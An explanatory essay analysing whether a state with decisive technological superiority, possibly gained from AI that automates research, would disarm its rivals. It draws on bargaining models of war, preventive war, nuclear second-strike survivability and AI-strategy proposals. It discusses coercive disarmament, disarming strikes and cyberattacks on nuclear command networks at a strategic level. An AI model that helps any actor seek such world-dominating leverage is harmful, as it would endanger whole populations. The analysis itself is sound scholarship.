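# Would a State with Decisive Technological Superiority Disarm Its Rivals?

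## What is decisive superiority, and what could a state do with it?

Decisive technological superiority is a lead in weapons, and in the science and industry behind them, so large that a state's rivals can neither defend themselves against it nor punish it for attacking. No state has ever held such a lead over the whole world. The United States came closest from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs, and some prominent Americans wanted to use the monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. The argument has returned in a new form because some researchers expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to give one country such a lead.

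A state with decisive superiority would have to choose whether to ignore its rivals, outgrow them, persuade or frighten them into giving up their weapons, destroy those weapons, or take over their countries. Strategists have studied parts of this choice since the start of the nuclear age, and most of the terms used to discuss it come from them.

### How large a lead counts as decisive

The usual term is *decisive strategic advantage*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead, technological or otherwise, that would let its holder achieve "complete world domination". Bostrom was thinking of whoever first builds a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything, but the definition fits any holder and any technology. The term describes an ability, and Bostrom treated separately the question of whether the holder would use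 it to set up a *singleton*. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) had described a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to ward off any threat to its own supremacy. He thought a project run by people might have several reasons not to set one up.

Later writers have adjusted the definition. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use a stricter one, in which the holder must be able to get its way across every kind of power and stay in that position indefinitely. A state could easily have that power without being able to keep it, as the short American atomic monopoly suggests. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, offers a more practical test, in which an actor has the advantage if it can, acting alone, stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own while it continues developing,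 and if it plausibly has the political will to do so. The condition about stopping rivals is useful because it makes a kind of disarmament central to what "decisive" means. But requiring political will excludes any state that would never use its lead, so the definition itself settles what superior states would choose.

The standard also depends on the date. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives the example of a technology that could have let a state dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. The most relevant change since then is that several countries can destroy an attacker's cities within an hour.

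*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for managing rivalry between states over AI, distinguishes two kinds of superiority by whether the rival can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. *Subnuclear dominance* is superiority in everything short of nuclear war. The leader could win a naval battle or cripple a rival's power grid more or less at will, but the rival could still destroy the leader's cities with nuclear weapons, and both would know it. Under a *strategic monopoly*, the rival can no longer retaliate even with nuclear weapons, and the leader can "reshape world affairs on its own terms" (*Superintelligence Strategy*, quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

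Only the monopoly meets Bostrom's definition against a nuclear power. The two are nearly equivalent against a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed protector. So a state might have a decisive advantage over most of the world and still have to bargain with a few governments. Scholars of international relations also use a weaker idea, the *unipolar lead*, in which one state is far stronger than any other and no coalition can match it. The standard example is the United States after the Soviet collapse of 1991, and even then it could not have safely taken over Russia.

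### Deterrence, and what would break it

*Deterrence* means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would lose more than it would gain. Between nuclear powers, it depends on *second-strike capability*, which means having enough hidden, hardened or mobile weapons to do unacceptable damage even after the enemy's strongest first strike. When two states both have this capability, a first strike would be suicidal for either side, a stand-off that strategists call *mutual assured destruction*. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, called this a key check on what even a very advanced state can impose on a much less advanced one.

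In pimpale's account, the stand-off depends on three conditions, and a lead is decisive over a nuclear power only if it removes at least one of them. The victim's leaders must be able and willing to order retaliation. Enough of their weapons must survive to carry it out. The retaliation must also do harm that the attacker cares about, which missile defences or very good shelters could prevent.

A *decapitation* strike targets a rival's leaders and their lines of command. A *counterforce* strike targets military forces, especially the missiles, bombers and submarines that would be used to retaliate. A *countervalue* strike targets cities and industry, and is the usual form of retaliation. A *disarming strike* is meant to destroy or disable a rival's weapons before the rival can use them, without necessarily taking territory. Whether such a strike could ever be reliable against a large nuclear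 arsenal is disputed.

*Strategic stability* is the condition in which no state sees a gain in striking first, either during a crisis or ahead of a shift in power. New technology can upset it in both cases. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes the crisis case, in which some technologies shorten the time leaders have to decide, making them more likely to misread what the other side is doing. Ahead of a shift in power, the temptation to strike builds more slowly, as a state comes to expect that fighting later will go worse than fighting now.

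War for that second reason is *preventive war*. It differs from *pre-emptive war*, which a state starts because an attack on it seems imminent. Governments tend to prefer the label "pre-emptive" because a state facing imminent attack has a much better claim to be defending itself. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 to keep it from getting nuclear weapons, Israeli officials called the strike pre-emptive, although the danger they described lay in the future and Israel chose the date.

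A growing technological lead gives both sides a motive for preventive war. The leader may want to strike before a rival catches up, and the rival may want to strike while its weapons still work. Patell and Guest focus mostly on the rival's motive. The rival fears what they call *trampling*, the use of a decisive advantage to end another country's existence as an independent state.

### The ladder of options

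The table lists a superior state's options roughly in order of how much each takes from the rival, from least to most.

| What the superior state does | What the rival keeps | What the rival loses |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | Weapons, research, territory, government | Any assurance that depends on its own strength |
| Outgrows it | The same, on paper | Relative weight, and in time the military value of its arsenal |
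| Buys or negotiates its disarmament | Territory, government, and whatever the bargain pays | Weapons or the right to build them, and so the means to enforce the bargain |
| Coerces its disarmament | Territory and government, for as long as the stronger state allows | Weapons, and much of its freedom to refuse the next demand |
| Disarms it by force | Most of its territory, perhaps its government | Weapons, the people near them, and possibly much more if the strike goes wrong |
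| Conquers it or replaces its government | Its population, less the dead | Independence |

*Restraint* is a dominant state's deliberate policy of not threatening its rivals' survival, although it could. A restrained state may still compete hard over trade or influence. It also doesn't have to slow its technological development. Patell and Guest apply the word to a United States that already has AI capable of overpowering others, and they treat never building such a system as a different strategy.

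Outgrowing rivals is easy to overlook because it happens gradually. RAND, the American research organisation, uses the term *decisive economic advantage* for one version of it, in which an early lead in human-level AI turns into a lasting, self-reinforcing dominance. The rival keeps all its warheads, but they protect a shrinking share of the world's wealth, and the leader may eventually build defences that make them useless. For the rival, this could have the same result as disarmament, but later and with no particular moment at which to object.

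Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, advocates negotiated disarmament in *Situational Awareness* (2024), which many people in the American government and technology industry have read. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he proposes that the United States wait until it is clearly going to win the race for superintelligence, then offer China and other adversaries noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting a nonproliferation regime. But he expects the adversaries to see that "their only option is to come to the table", and a bargain that one party cannot refuse is close to *coerced disarmament*, in which a rival gives up its weapons or the means of making them under threat, perhaps for compensation, without a war.

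People usually associate disarmament with warheads, but in writing on AI the target is often the rival's AI programme: its data centres, chips and researchers. Amadori and colleagues describe a leading state that uses its advantage to shut down every other AI programme, by threat or by military action. A rival might lose its laboratories this way but keep its missiles for years, until the leader's technology was so advanced that the missiles no longer deterred anyone.

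### Why "disarm or attack" is not a clean choice

The ladder puts two separate things on a single scale. One is the means, which can be consent, threat or force. The other is how much the stronger state takes, from a research programme to the whole government. A state can use force for a limited aim, such as destroying one laboratory, or pursue a much larger one, such as surrender, by threat alone. Because a disarming strike is also an attack in the ordinary sense, the question "Would it disarm them or attack them?" has no good answer until someone specifies which kind of disarmament is meant.

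The peaceful versions also depend on the violent ones. A threat works only if the rival believes it, and a state whose bluff fails has to strike or back down. Even a treaty may need force behind it. One of pimpale's examples is an international agreement to pool AI development in a single joint laboratory, with harsh punishments for any country that defects. The agreement would give whoever leads the project a decisive advantage, even if no fighting occurred.

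The need for secrecy can lead a state to strike a rival rather than threaten it. As pimpale points out, some capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, still work after their owner reveals them, while others work only if the victim does not know about them. Suppose a state has found a flaw in a rival's command network that would let it block a launch order. If it revealed this in an ultimatum, the rival would look for the flaw and repair it, so the state cannot easily use the flaw to bargain. Coerced disarmament is therefore harder when a state's lead depends on hidden weaknesses than when an equal lead depends on capabilities everyone can see, and a disarming strike is relatively more attractive.

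A rival that gives up its weapons also gives up its protection against further demands. Both sides might prefer to avoid war through a deal in which the weaker state disarms but keeps its government. The deal can still fail, because the stronger state will later be able to break its word with few consequences, and the weaker state can foresee this. Bargaining theorists call this a *commitment problem*. A rival's response to a demand for its weapons depends on whether it expects conquest to follow, so the rungs are not independent.

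Recent events give a weaker state some reason to worry that a war to disarm it might also aim to replace its government. Israel's campaign of June 2025 targeted Iran's nuclear programme. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The American government's stated reasons ranged from stopping an Iranian bomb to bringing the opposition to power.

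### Why AI has revived the question

For most of the nuclear age, a decisive lead over another great power seemed unattainable because rivals never stayed far enough behind. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. In the other strategic technologies that Bostrom compared, such as satellites and long-range missiles, the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union ranged from about a month to five years. That is roughly one generation of weapons, which is seldom enough to make an enemy helpless.

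AI might change how much military advantage a technological lead gives. In the argument that Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine", AI systems do most AI research. They produce better systems, which produce still better ones, so progress speeds up. The leader uses the same systems for military work, such as cyberweapons, missile defence or drone swarms in enormous numbers, and might make decades of military progress in a few years.

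Automating research could turn a short lead into a large technological gap. If automation makes research *k* times as fast, and a rival reaches the same speed *L* years after the leader, the leader will by then be about *k* × *L* years ahead, measured in years of progress at the old pace. With a tenfold speed-up, a delay of six months becomes five years. The four years between the first American and Soviet bombs would become forty, about the time from the biplanes of 1918 to the first intercontinental missiles. Carl Shulman (2011) argued early on that a rival only months behind could be many technological generations behind, and that such a gap is much more likely than any single new weapon to let the leader "safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals".

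The weak points in this argument are *k* and *L*, which could both be smaller than assumed. Turning a design into a usable weapon still takes physical tests, factories and trained forces, and pimpale notes that a novel weapon may fail the first time it is used in combat. If only the design work gets faster, the speed-up that matters for war could be far smaller than the speed-up in the laboratory. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an article on AI Frontiers, partly answers this objection. It estimates that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, which would speed up production as well. The delay could also shrink because secrets leak. Several countries may also go through the acceleration at the same time if it takes years rather than weeks, which pimpale thinks is more likely with present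 methods.

Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive advantage will prove possible. They add that rivals may act on the fear of one regardless, so the question matters in practice even before anyone knows whether such an advantage is possible. It also matters even though private companies, rather than governments, are building the most advanced systems. The American government already has military contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and it could form closer ties with them. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers took the company's success as a measure of American state power.

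## Why might it prefer disarming rivals to fighting them or leaving them alone?

War destroys things that both sides want, so a much stronger state can often get more by threatening to fight than by fighting. Leaving the rival alone avoids the destruction but gives the rival time to catch up. A deal in which the rival gives up its weapons seems to avoid both problems, which is the main reason to think a superior state would try to disarm its rivals before trying anything worse. But the rival has to believe it will be safe afterwards.

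Political scientists have studied this choice with simple mathematical models of bargaining. The models treat each state as a single rational decision-maker, which no real state is, but researchers can use them to check when disarmament is the leader's best option and when it only seems to be.

### Why a deal usually beats a war

The political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that both sides in a dispute know beforehand that a war will be costly. Whatever division of land or influence the war ends with, both would have been better off agreeing to that division without fighting. So even if one or both sides expected to gain from a war, an explanation of it also has to cover why they couldn't find a deal that both preferred.

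In Fearon's model, two states divide something worth 1. If they fight, the first state wins with probability *p* and the winner takes everything, but whoever wins, the first state loses *a* and the second loses *b* from the fighting. The first state can expect *p* − *a* from war, and the second can expect 1 − *p* − *b*. Both prefer any peaceful division that gives the first state more than *p* − *a* but less than *p* + *b*. Fearon calls this interval the *bargaining range*, and its width is *a* + *b*, their combined losses from fighting. The range exists even when one state is almost certain to win, although the available deals may then be close to surrender by the other.

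Suppose the stake is worth 100, and the superior state (the leader) would win a war with probability 0.8. The leader would lose 20 by fighting and the rival would lose 10. The leader then expects 80 − 20 = 60 from war, the rival expects 20 − 10 = 10, and the war destroys the other 30. If the leader instead demands the rival's weapons but leaves it with 25, which might consist of its territory, its government and some aid, the leader gets 75. Each side then gets 15 more than it would expect from war.

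The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory that both sides are trying to estimate, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the stake is divisible. Fearon thought these assumptions were mild. The stake is usually divisible if states can pay each other. For example, the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

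Rational states can still fail to reach a deal, and Fearon found two convincing reasons. One is a commitment problem, which is the main obstacle to disarmament. The other is *private information*. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to exaggerate that strength. In the example, a rival that wrongly thought its chances of winning were even would expect 40 from war. The leader wants at least 60, so there would be nothing left to bargain over.

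Talking may not correct a rival's underestimate of a state's strength. Before the war of 1904, most Russian observers underrated the Japanese military. Japan couldn't change their minds by announcing how good its forces were, because Russia had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. A state with a secret lead in AI could be in the same position. Oscar Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, points out that satellites can help estimate a country's data-centre capacity but can't easily show which algorithms the data centres are running. Working out how good those algorithms are will get harder as companies keep their best models internal for longer.

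Making a demand also gives the rival warning. Suppose a surprise attack would raise the leader's chance of winning from 80% to 98%. Its expected payoff from attacking would rise to 78, more than the 75 it gets from the deal. A harsher deal that left the rival 15 would still be better for both sides than fighting. But if striking first makes a large enough difference, no peaceful arrangement is stable, because at least one side will always do better by attacking without notice.

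### Why leaving the rival alone can look worse than war

If the balance of power never changed, the leader would have little reason to disarm anyone. At the present odds, the bargaining range runs from 60 to 90 for the leader. If the two sides settle at the midpoint, the leader gets 75, the same as it gets from disarmament, and the rival keeps its weapons. So in this example, disarming the rival benefits the leader only by stopping the rival from catching up.

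Suppose the rival would catch up to even odds if the leader did nothing. War would then be worth 30 to the leader and 40 to the rival. The leader could expect somewhere between 30 and 60 from a bargain, and the midpoint is 45. Fighting now gives it 60. War therefore beats waiting, and disarmament, at 75, beats war. (This counts only the final settlement. If the leader expected to enjoy its advantage for decades first, waiting would be worth more.)

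In Fearon's account of preventive war, a leading state in decline fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. He gives the example of German leaders in 1914, who worried about Russia's growing army. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where its interests conflicted with those of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise.

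Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a general rule for when such situations end in war. The rule depends on the rising side's fallback, meaning what it could get by fighting. If the fallback grows in a single step by more than the surplus the two sides save by not fighting, the rising side can't credibly promise enough to prevent war. In the example, the rival's fallback grows from 10 to 40, an increase of 30, and the surplus is also 30, so the case is exactly at the threshold. A leader that could somehow hold out for the best possible terms after the rival caught up would get 60, the same as from war. Any less favourable split, or any further growth in the rival's power, makes war the better choice.

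The speed of the change therefore matters. If the same shift took place over many years, the leader could adjust the bargain along the way. The argument about automated research in the previous section is partly that AI would make the shifts too large and sudden for such adjustments.

A state usually decides whether to try to catch up, however, and it may be deterred from trying. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments rather than from economic growth that nobody controls. If the stronger state can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the weaker state from making it, and peace lasts. If it can't, the weaker state may be tempted to build the weapons secretly and reveal them only once they are built. The stronger state knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme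 exists.

Superiority can make this danger worse. In the example, a leader that suspects a secret programme gets 60 from war. If it doesn't attack, it gets 75 if its suspicion is wrong and 45 if it is right, so it attacks only if it thinks a programme is more likely than not. If better technology cuts the leader's losses from war from 20 to 5, the same calculation makes war worthwhile at a suspicion of just 25%. A state that loses less by fighting needs less evidence before it attacks, so it is more likely to attack a country that wasn't arming.

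### Why the rival might refuse a good offer

The rival would get 25 under the bargain and only 10 from war, but once it disarms, the leader can attack again and lose almost nothing. If the leader loses 2 in that attack and is certain to succeed, it gets 98. Keeping the bargain gives it only 75, so it gains 23 by breaking its word. A rival that foresees this will refuse the offer and keep its weapons, even though it may have to fight for an expected payoff of 10. The bargain works only if the leader would lose more than 23 in other ways by breaking it, such as through lost trade, lost allies or trouble at home.

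A more generous offer increases the leader's incentive to cheat. If the leader promises the rival 40 rather than 25, it gains 38 by breaking the promise rather than 23. The least the rival would accept is slightly more than 10, and even that promise requires a penalty of more than 8 to deter cheating. This suggests that the leader can't solve the problem just by offering more for the weapons, unless it offers something it can't take back.

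However, the rival doesn't need to be certain that the leader will keep its promise. If betrayal would leave the rival with nothing, it should still accept 25 as long as it thinks the chance of betrayal is below 60%. Refusal follows strictly only if the rival is sure that the leader will do whatever benefits the leader most. Patell and Guest similarly think that restraint becomes more feasible when adversaries are uncertain about American intentions and capabilities. A section below covers how a superior state might make its promise believable.

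Fearon describes bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power, and weapons are a special case. In his historical example, Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland in 1939, apparently because he thought they were needed to defend Leningrad. The islands were not worth a war to the Finns, but Finnish leaders didn't trust Stalin not to use them to press for more, and their refusal led to the Winter War. A demand for a country's whole arsenal raises the same fear much more strongly.

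### Why a freeze might work better than disarmament

There may be a less drastic way than war to stop the rival from catching up. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, suggests that states could bargain over power itself, not only over territory and other benefits. In his model, every offer divides both the territory and the resources that will determine who would win a war in the next period. A rising state can then give up some of its future strength in advance. With complete information, and if the two states can divide power freely, war never happens in the model, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been.

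In the example, a freeze would mean that the rival agrees to stay at its present strength rather than disarm. The leader would still get 75. Because the rival would keep its weapons, attacking it would still give the leader only 60, so the leader would have no reason to break the agreement. On these numbers, a freeze gives the leader as much as disarmament does, without requiring the rival to trust the leader.

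States have made agreements of this kind. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their navies. The United States, whose fleet was growing fastest, scrapped both finished ships and ships still under construction. Because the rising power gave something up, the treaty is an awkward precedent for proposals in which the leader disarms everyone else. If AI is making the leader stronger each year, Chadefaux's solution would require the leader to limit itself.

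One reason a superior state might demand full disarmament is to avoid paying for an armed peace forever. Powell shows that a state may prefer war when the long-run cost of deterring its rival exceeds the cost of trying to remove the threat. If guarding against a frozen but still armed rival costs the leader 20 in the example, the freeze is worth only 55, and war is again better. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into a kind of dictatorship. Disarmament would save the leader this expense and save the rival its own military budget.

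Another reason is that some kinds of power can't be gained or lost gradually. Fearon showed in later work, which both Powell and Chadefaux discuss, that a state can make a long series of small demands without causing a war if each concession shifts the balance only slightly. Each demand takes just enough that the other side is indifferent between giving in and fighting. A patient leader might disarm a rival gradually this way. But Fearon's result can fail if a single concession shifts the balance sharply, as gaining a first nuclear weapon does and losing the last survivable one presumably would. Chadefaux found that it can also fail when the two states differ in how much they value the future.

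He lists further difficulties that seem likely to apply to AI. The resources that make a state powerful may also make it rich, as data centres do, and China may not want to slow its economy to reassure its neighbours. A country that disarms to satisfy one rival also becomes weaker against all the others. If China gave up missiles to satisfy the United States, it would have fewer to deter India or Russia. Leaders can also suffer at home for agreeing to disarm. After Japan accepted further naval limits in 1930, an assassin shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi, whose agreement many right-wing politicians and army officers had considered treason.

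A freeze also needs inspection, which can itself be dangerous. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, begin with a puzzle much like Fearon's, which is why states spend resources on arming that both sides could save by negotiating. They argue that arms control is rare because the monitoring needed to show that a state is complying can also make that state easier to attack. For example, an inspector who can count missiles may also learn where they are.

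Inspections can expose a country's secrets, which can give the weaker side a reason to refuse even a fair agreement. Eisenhower's Open Skies plan of 1955 would have allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to photograph each other's territory from the air. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Soviet security then depended partly on hiding how weak the country was, so the plan would have given the Americans an intelligence windfall. Inspecting an AI programme could be at least as intrusive. Inspectors might need access to a data centre's software to check what it is training, and that access could help them steal the software or find ways to sabotage it.

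The conflict is less severe for total disarmament, because a state with no weapons has no hidden launchers for an inspector to reveal. But a disarmed state also can't punish a broken promise. So the rival may reject disarmament because it couldn't reverse it, even if the leader would accept that arrangement. The leader may in turn reject a freeze that the rival would accept, because it couldn't inspect the rival's weapons.

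### What a small chance of retaliation does to the threat

Everything so far assumes that the leader's losses from war are only 20. If the rival has nuclear weapons, however, some might survive the leader's attack. Suppose there is a 5% chance of retaliation that would inflict a loss of 1,000, ten times the value of the whole stake. That adds an expected loss of 50, so war is now worth 10 rather than 60.

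Waiting also becomes less attractive, because the leader will later bargain with a weaker threat. At even odds, war would be worth −20 to the leader, while the rival would still concede up to 60 to avoid fighting, so the midpoint is 20. Waiting is a poor option, but it is now better than war.

| Leader's expected payoff | No chance of retaliation | 5% chance of retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 60 | 10 |
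| Waiting, then bargaining at even odds | 45 | 20 |
| Disarmament that leaves the rival 25 | 75 | 75 |

The leader would still want the disarmament deal. But a rival that knows these numbers can refuse an ultimatum, because the leader would then rather wait than attack. The leader could try to buy the weapons, but the rival expects to get 80 by waiting, so it would want at least that much for them.

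With these numbers, the threat stops being credible once the chance of retaliation is above 3%. The ultimatum works only if the leader is more than 97% sure of escaping retaliation and the rival knows it. A state can therefore have a large enough lead to win almost any war and still be unable to disarm a nuclear power by threat.

A rival's growing arsenal can restore the leader's motive for striking early. The calculation above assumes a 5% chance of retaliation whether the leader attacks now or later. If the leader expects that chance to rise above 7% by the time the rival has caught up, attacking now is again better than waiting. Both sides may therefore be in the most danger when the rival is weakest. Calls to attack a new nuclear power while its arsenal is still small rest on this reasoning, and Bertrand Russell applied something like it to the Soviet Union in the 1940s.

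### What AI writers have proposed

Most proposals for using a lead in AI also combine a threat with an offer. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wants to offer China a deal late in the race, partly for the reason Fearon's model suggests: it would avoid a standoff or a desperate Chinese attempt to sabotage American AI projects. He rejects an earlier treaty because a few months' lead could be decisive, so either side would be too tempted to race ahead in secret.

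Aschenbrenner's model for the deal is nuclear nonproliferation, in which the United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology and backed the arrangement with its military power. This precedent is weaker than it looks because the bargain mainly kept countries without nuclear weapons from getting them, while the Soviet Union and China kept theirs. Aschenbrenner also cites the Washington Naval Treaty as a case in which arms limits during rapid change reduced stability, whereas Chadefaux uses it to show that states can successfully bargain over power. Both readings have some support, since the treaty eased the rivalry between Britain and the United States, but Japan left the system in the 1930s.

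Timing is a more basic problem. Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition beat one of the world's largest armies in about 100 hours of ground fighting and lost fewer than 300 people. If that comparison is right, the leader could expect few losses and nearly certain victory in a war, so the rival would have to accept almost any terms. But the rival would also have the least reason to trust the guarantee of noninterference at that point, because the United States could break it with so little risk. If the United States made the offer earlier, the rival would be more able to protect itself, and so more able to believe the promise.

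Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a more gradual version in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain a lead, partly by limiting its adversaries' access to advanced chips. It would use AI to build military superiority and share the benefits of AI with a growing number of countries that supported it. As the coalition grew, its adversaries would become more isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain as everyone else. This approach has some of the advantages of making many small demands instead of a single large one, but it also gives the adversaries plenty of time to see what is happening.

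By 2026 the discussion had become more explicit about countries that refuse to disarm. In one version, a leading power or coalition first offers to guarantee every country's sovereignty if it accepts AI-run surveillance and gives up its most dangerous weapons. Nuclear powers get a somewhat larger share of the new wealth than other countries of their size, as compensation for their arsenals. If a country refuses, the coalition disables its weapons by force, perhaps with tiny drones that cut the wires of its missiles. This order, with a deal offered first and a disarming strike used only against holdouts, is what one would expect from the bargaining model.

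That version also gives the leader a reason to disarm even small countries that have no hope of ever matching it. As technology spreads, a poor country might become able to build terrible biological weapons. The leader could try to defend its own people, but they might have to live in bunkers or accept injections of protective nanobots, and voters would probably rather stop the other country from building the weapons. However, the compensation rewards countries for having weapons, which gives others a reason to acquire some before the offer comes.

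How far this applies depends on whether a lead in AI would remove the danger of retaliation. Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would be more likely than not to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A reader who had looked into the question put the chance below 10%, mainly because it is hard to be sure of destroying a rival's ability to retaliate. If the reader is right, most countries with a lead would fall in the right-hand column of the table, where they would like a deal but wouldn't carry out their threat.

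### What the model leaves out

The people who run a government may gain from a war that is bad for their country. Powell shows how this could happen when a ruling faction's hold on power depends on the outcome of a dispute. Suppose the faction has a 50% chance of staying in power after a peaceful deal but a 90% chance after winning a war, and that whoever rules keeps nine-tenths of the country's gains. If the country had an 80% chance of victory, the faction would reject every deal the rival was willing to offer unless war destroyed more than about a third of what was at stake. A leader in this position might attack a rival that was ready to disarm.

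Leaders may also want things that a bargain can't give them. In the example, the most the rival would concede is 90, and war is worth 60. If a ruler valued the glory of conquest, or revenge for an old defeat, at more than 30, no concession would be enough. Fearon explicitly assumes that states don't enjoy fighting for its own sake, and he mentions Hitler as a possible exception to his assumption about gambling. *The puzzle of war*, an explainer on the EA Forum, lists irrational leaders and "unreasonable" preferences among the reasons wars still happen.

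A state that thinks communism, or democracy, is a permanent danger may not feel safe with a disarmed rival that keeps its political system, and it will then want to replace that system too. Powell's account of 1939 illustrates how learning more about an opponent can make war more likely. As Hitler's aims became clearer, British leaders didn't look for a better offer to make him. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

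Preferences can also work in the other direction. A government that hates the idea of killing millions of people would count war as a much greater loss than the 20 in the example, whatever its military advantage. It may be unwilling to enforce an ultimatum that a more ruthless government would issue without hesitation. The leader might also value each further gain less than the last. If it is already enormously rich, the last quarter of the stake may not be worth betraying anyone for.

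Governments also change, and a rival that trusts one president has to consider the next. Chadefaux counts this as an obstacle to agreements about power. But Jane Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that uncertainty from leadership transitions or social unrest can sometimes make arms control possible, according to a summary by New Books Network.

Even without these complications, the model wouldn't predict what a particular state will do. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compared explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The numbers in the example are invented, and fairly small changes to them would turn an ultimatum into a bluff. If the rival has nuclear weapons, the most important number is the chance that a disarming strike would fail.

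## Could it disarm a rival that has nuclear weapons?

No country has ever tried to destroy another country's nuclear arsenal, so nobody knows how likely such a strike is to fail. Analysts have to estimate the risk from what they know about submarines, missiles and sensors, but governments keep many of the details secret. Even the writers who expect AI to make a disarming strike possible don't think any state could carry one out against Russia or China today. People disagree about how long that will remain true.

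### Three ways to escape retaliation

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to escape retaliation in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. An attacker could destroy the rival's whole arsenal first (a *splendid first strike*), disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences strong enough to stop whatever the rival fired back. They doubt that AI will make any of these reliable, although they think very fast progress could change that.

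To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to defeat every method the rival uses to protect its weapons. The United States spreads its weapons across underground silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks, and Britain relies entirely on submarines. An attacker can know where the silos are, but it would also have to find every missile truck and every submarine at sea. It would then have to destroy all the weapons at nearly the same moment, while the rival tried to stop it.

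Nuclear command networks have many backups. The American one consists of more than 150 separate systems. Some countries also have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to threaten these networks, but they might only delay a response. An attacker also couldn't test its malware on the real network, because the rival might mistake the test for the start of a war.

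A country can arrange in advance to retaliate even if its leaders are dead. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", had a similar purpose. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. In most accounts, it would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the general staff didn't respond. The uncertainty probably helps the defender, because an attacker has to allow for the possibility that such a system works.

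Missile defence has to work in less than 30 minutes, the rough flight time between the United States and Russia or China. The rival can also send decoys along with its warheads, and decoys are often much cheaper than the interceptors fired at them. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but couldn't stop Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop a nuclear torpedo or a smuggled bomb.

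If a superior state combined these methods, none of them would have to be perfect. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a 2026 essay, suggests that disrupting command for a few minutes or hours would give an attacker more time to find the remaining weapons, and that defences would only have to stop the few missiles that survived. According to the essay, a strike on the weapons alone would be unlikely to succeed, but a combined attack could plausibly work for a state with a large enough lead.

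### Can a rival keep its weapons hidden?

Some of the traditional ways of protecting nuclear weapons have become less effective. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that accurate missiles have made hardened silos less protective, and that better sensors are making weapons harder to hide. According to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their summary of the article, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017.

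Their evidence on concealment is weaker. They note that the United States had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991 and now has better satellites, drones and ground sensors. But they call finding mobile forces a major challenge, and they think the strongest nuclear powers can keep their arsenals safe. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that the article gave no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. The objection matters less if the United States is the superior state, because it would then need to find Russian and Chinese submarines.

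Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely works through seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, and modern ones make very little noise compared with the ocean around them. They are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. Winter-Levy says that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one probably couldn't win in any meaningful sense.

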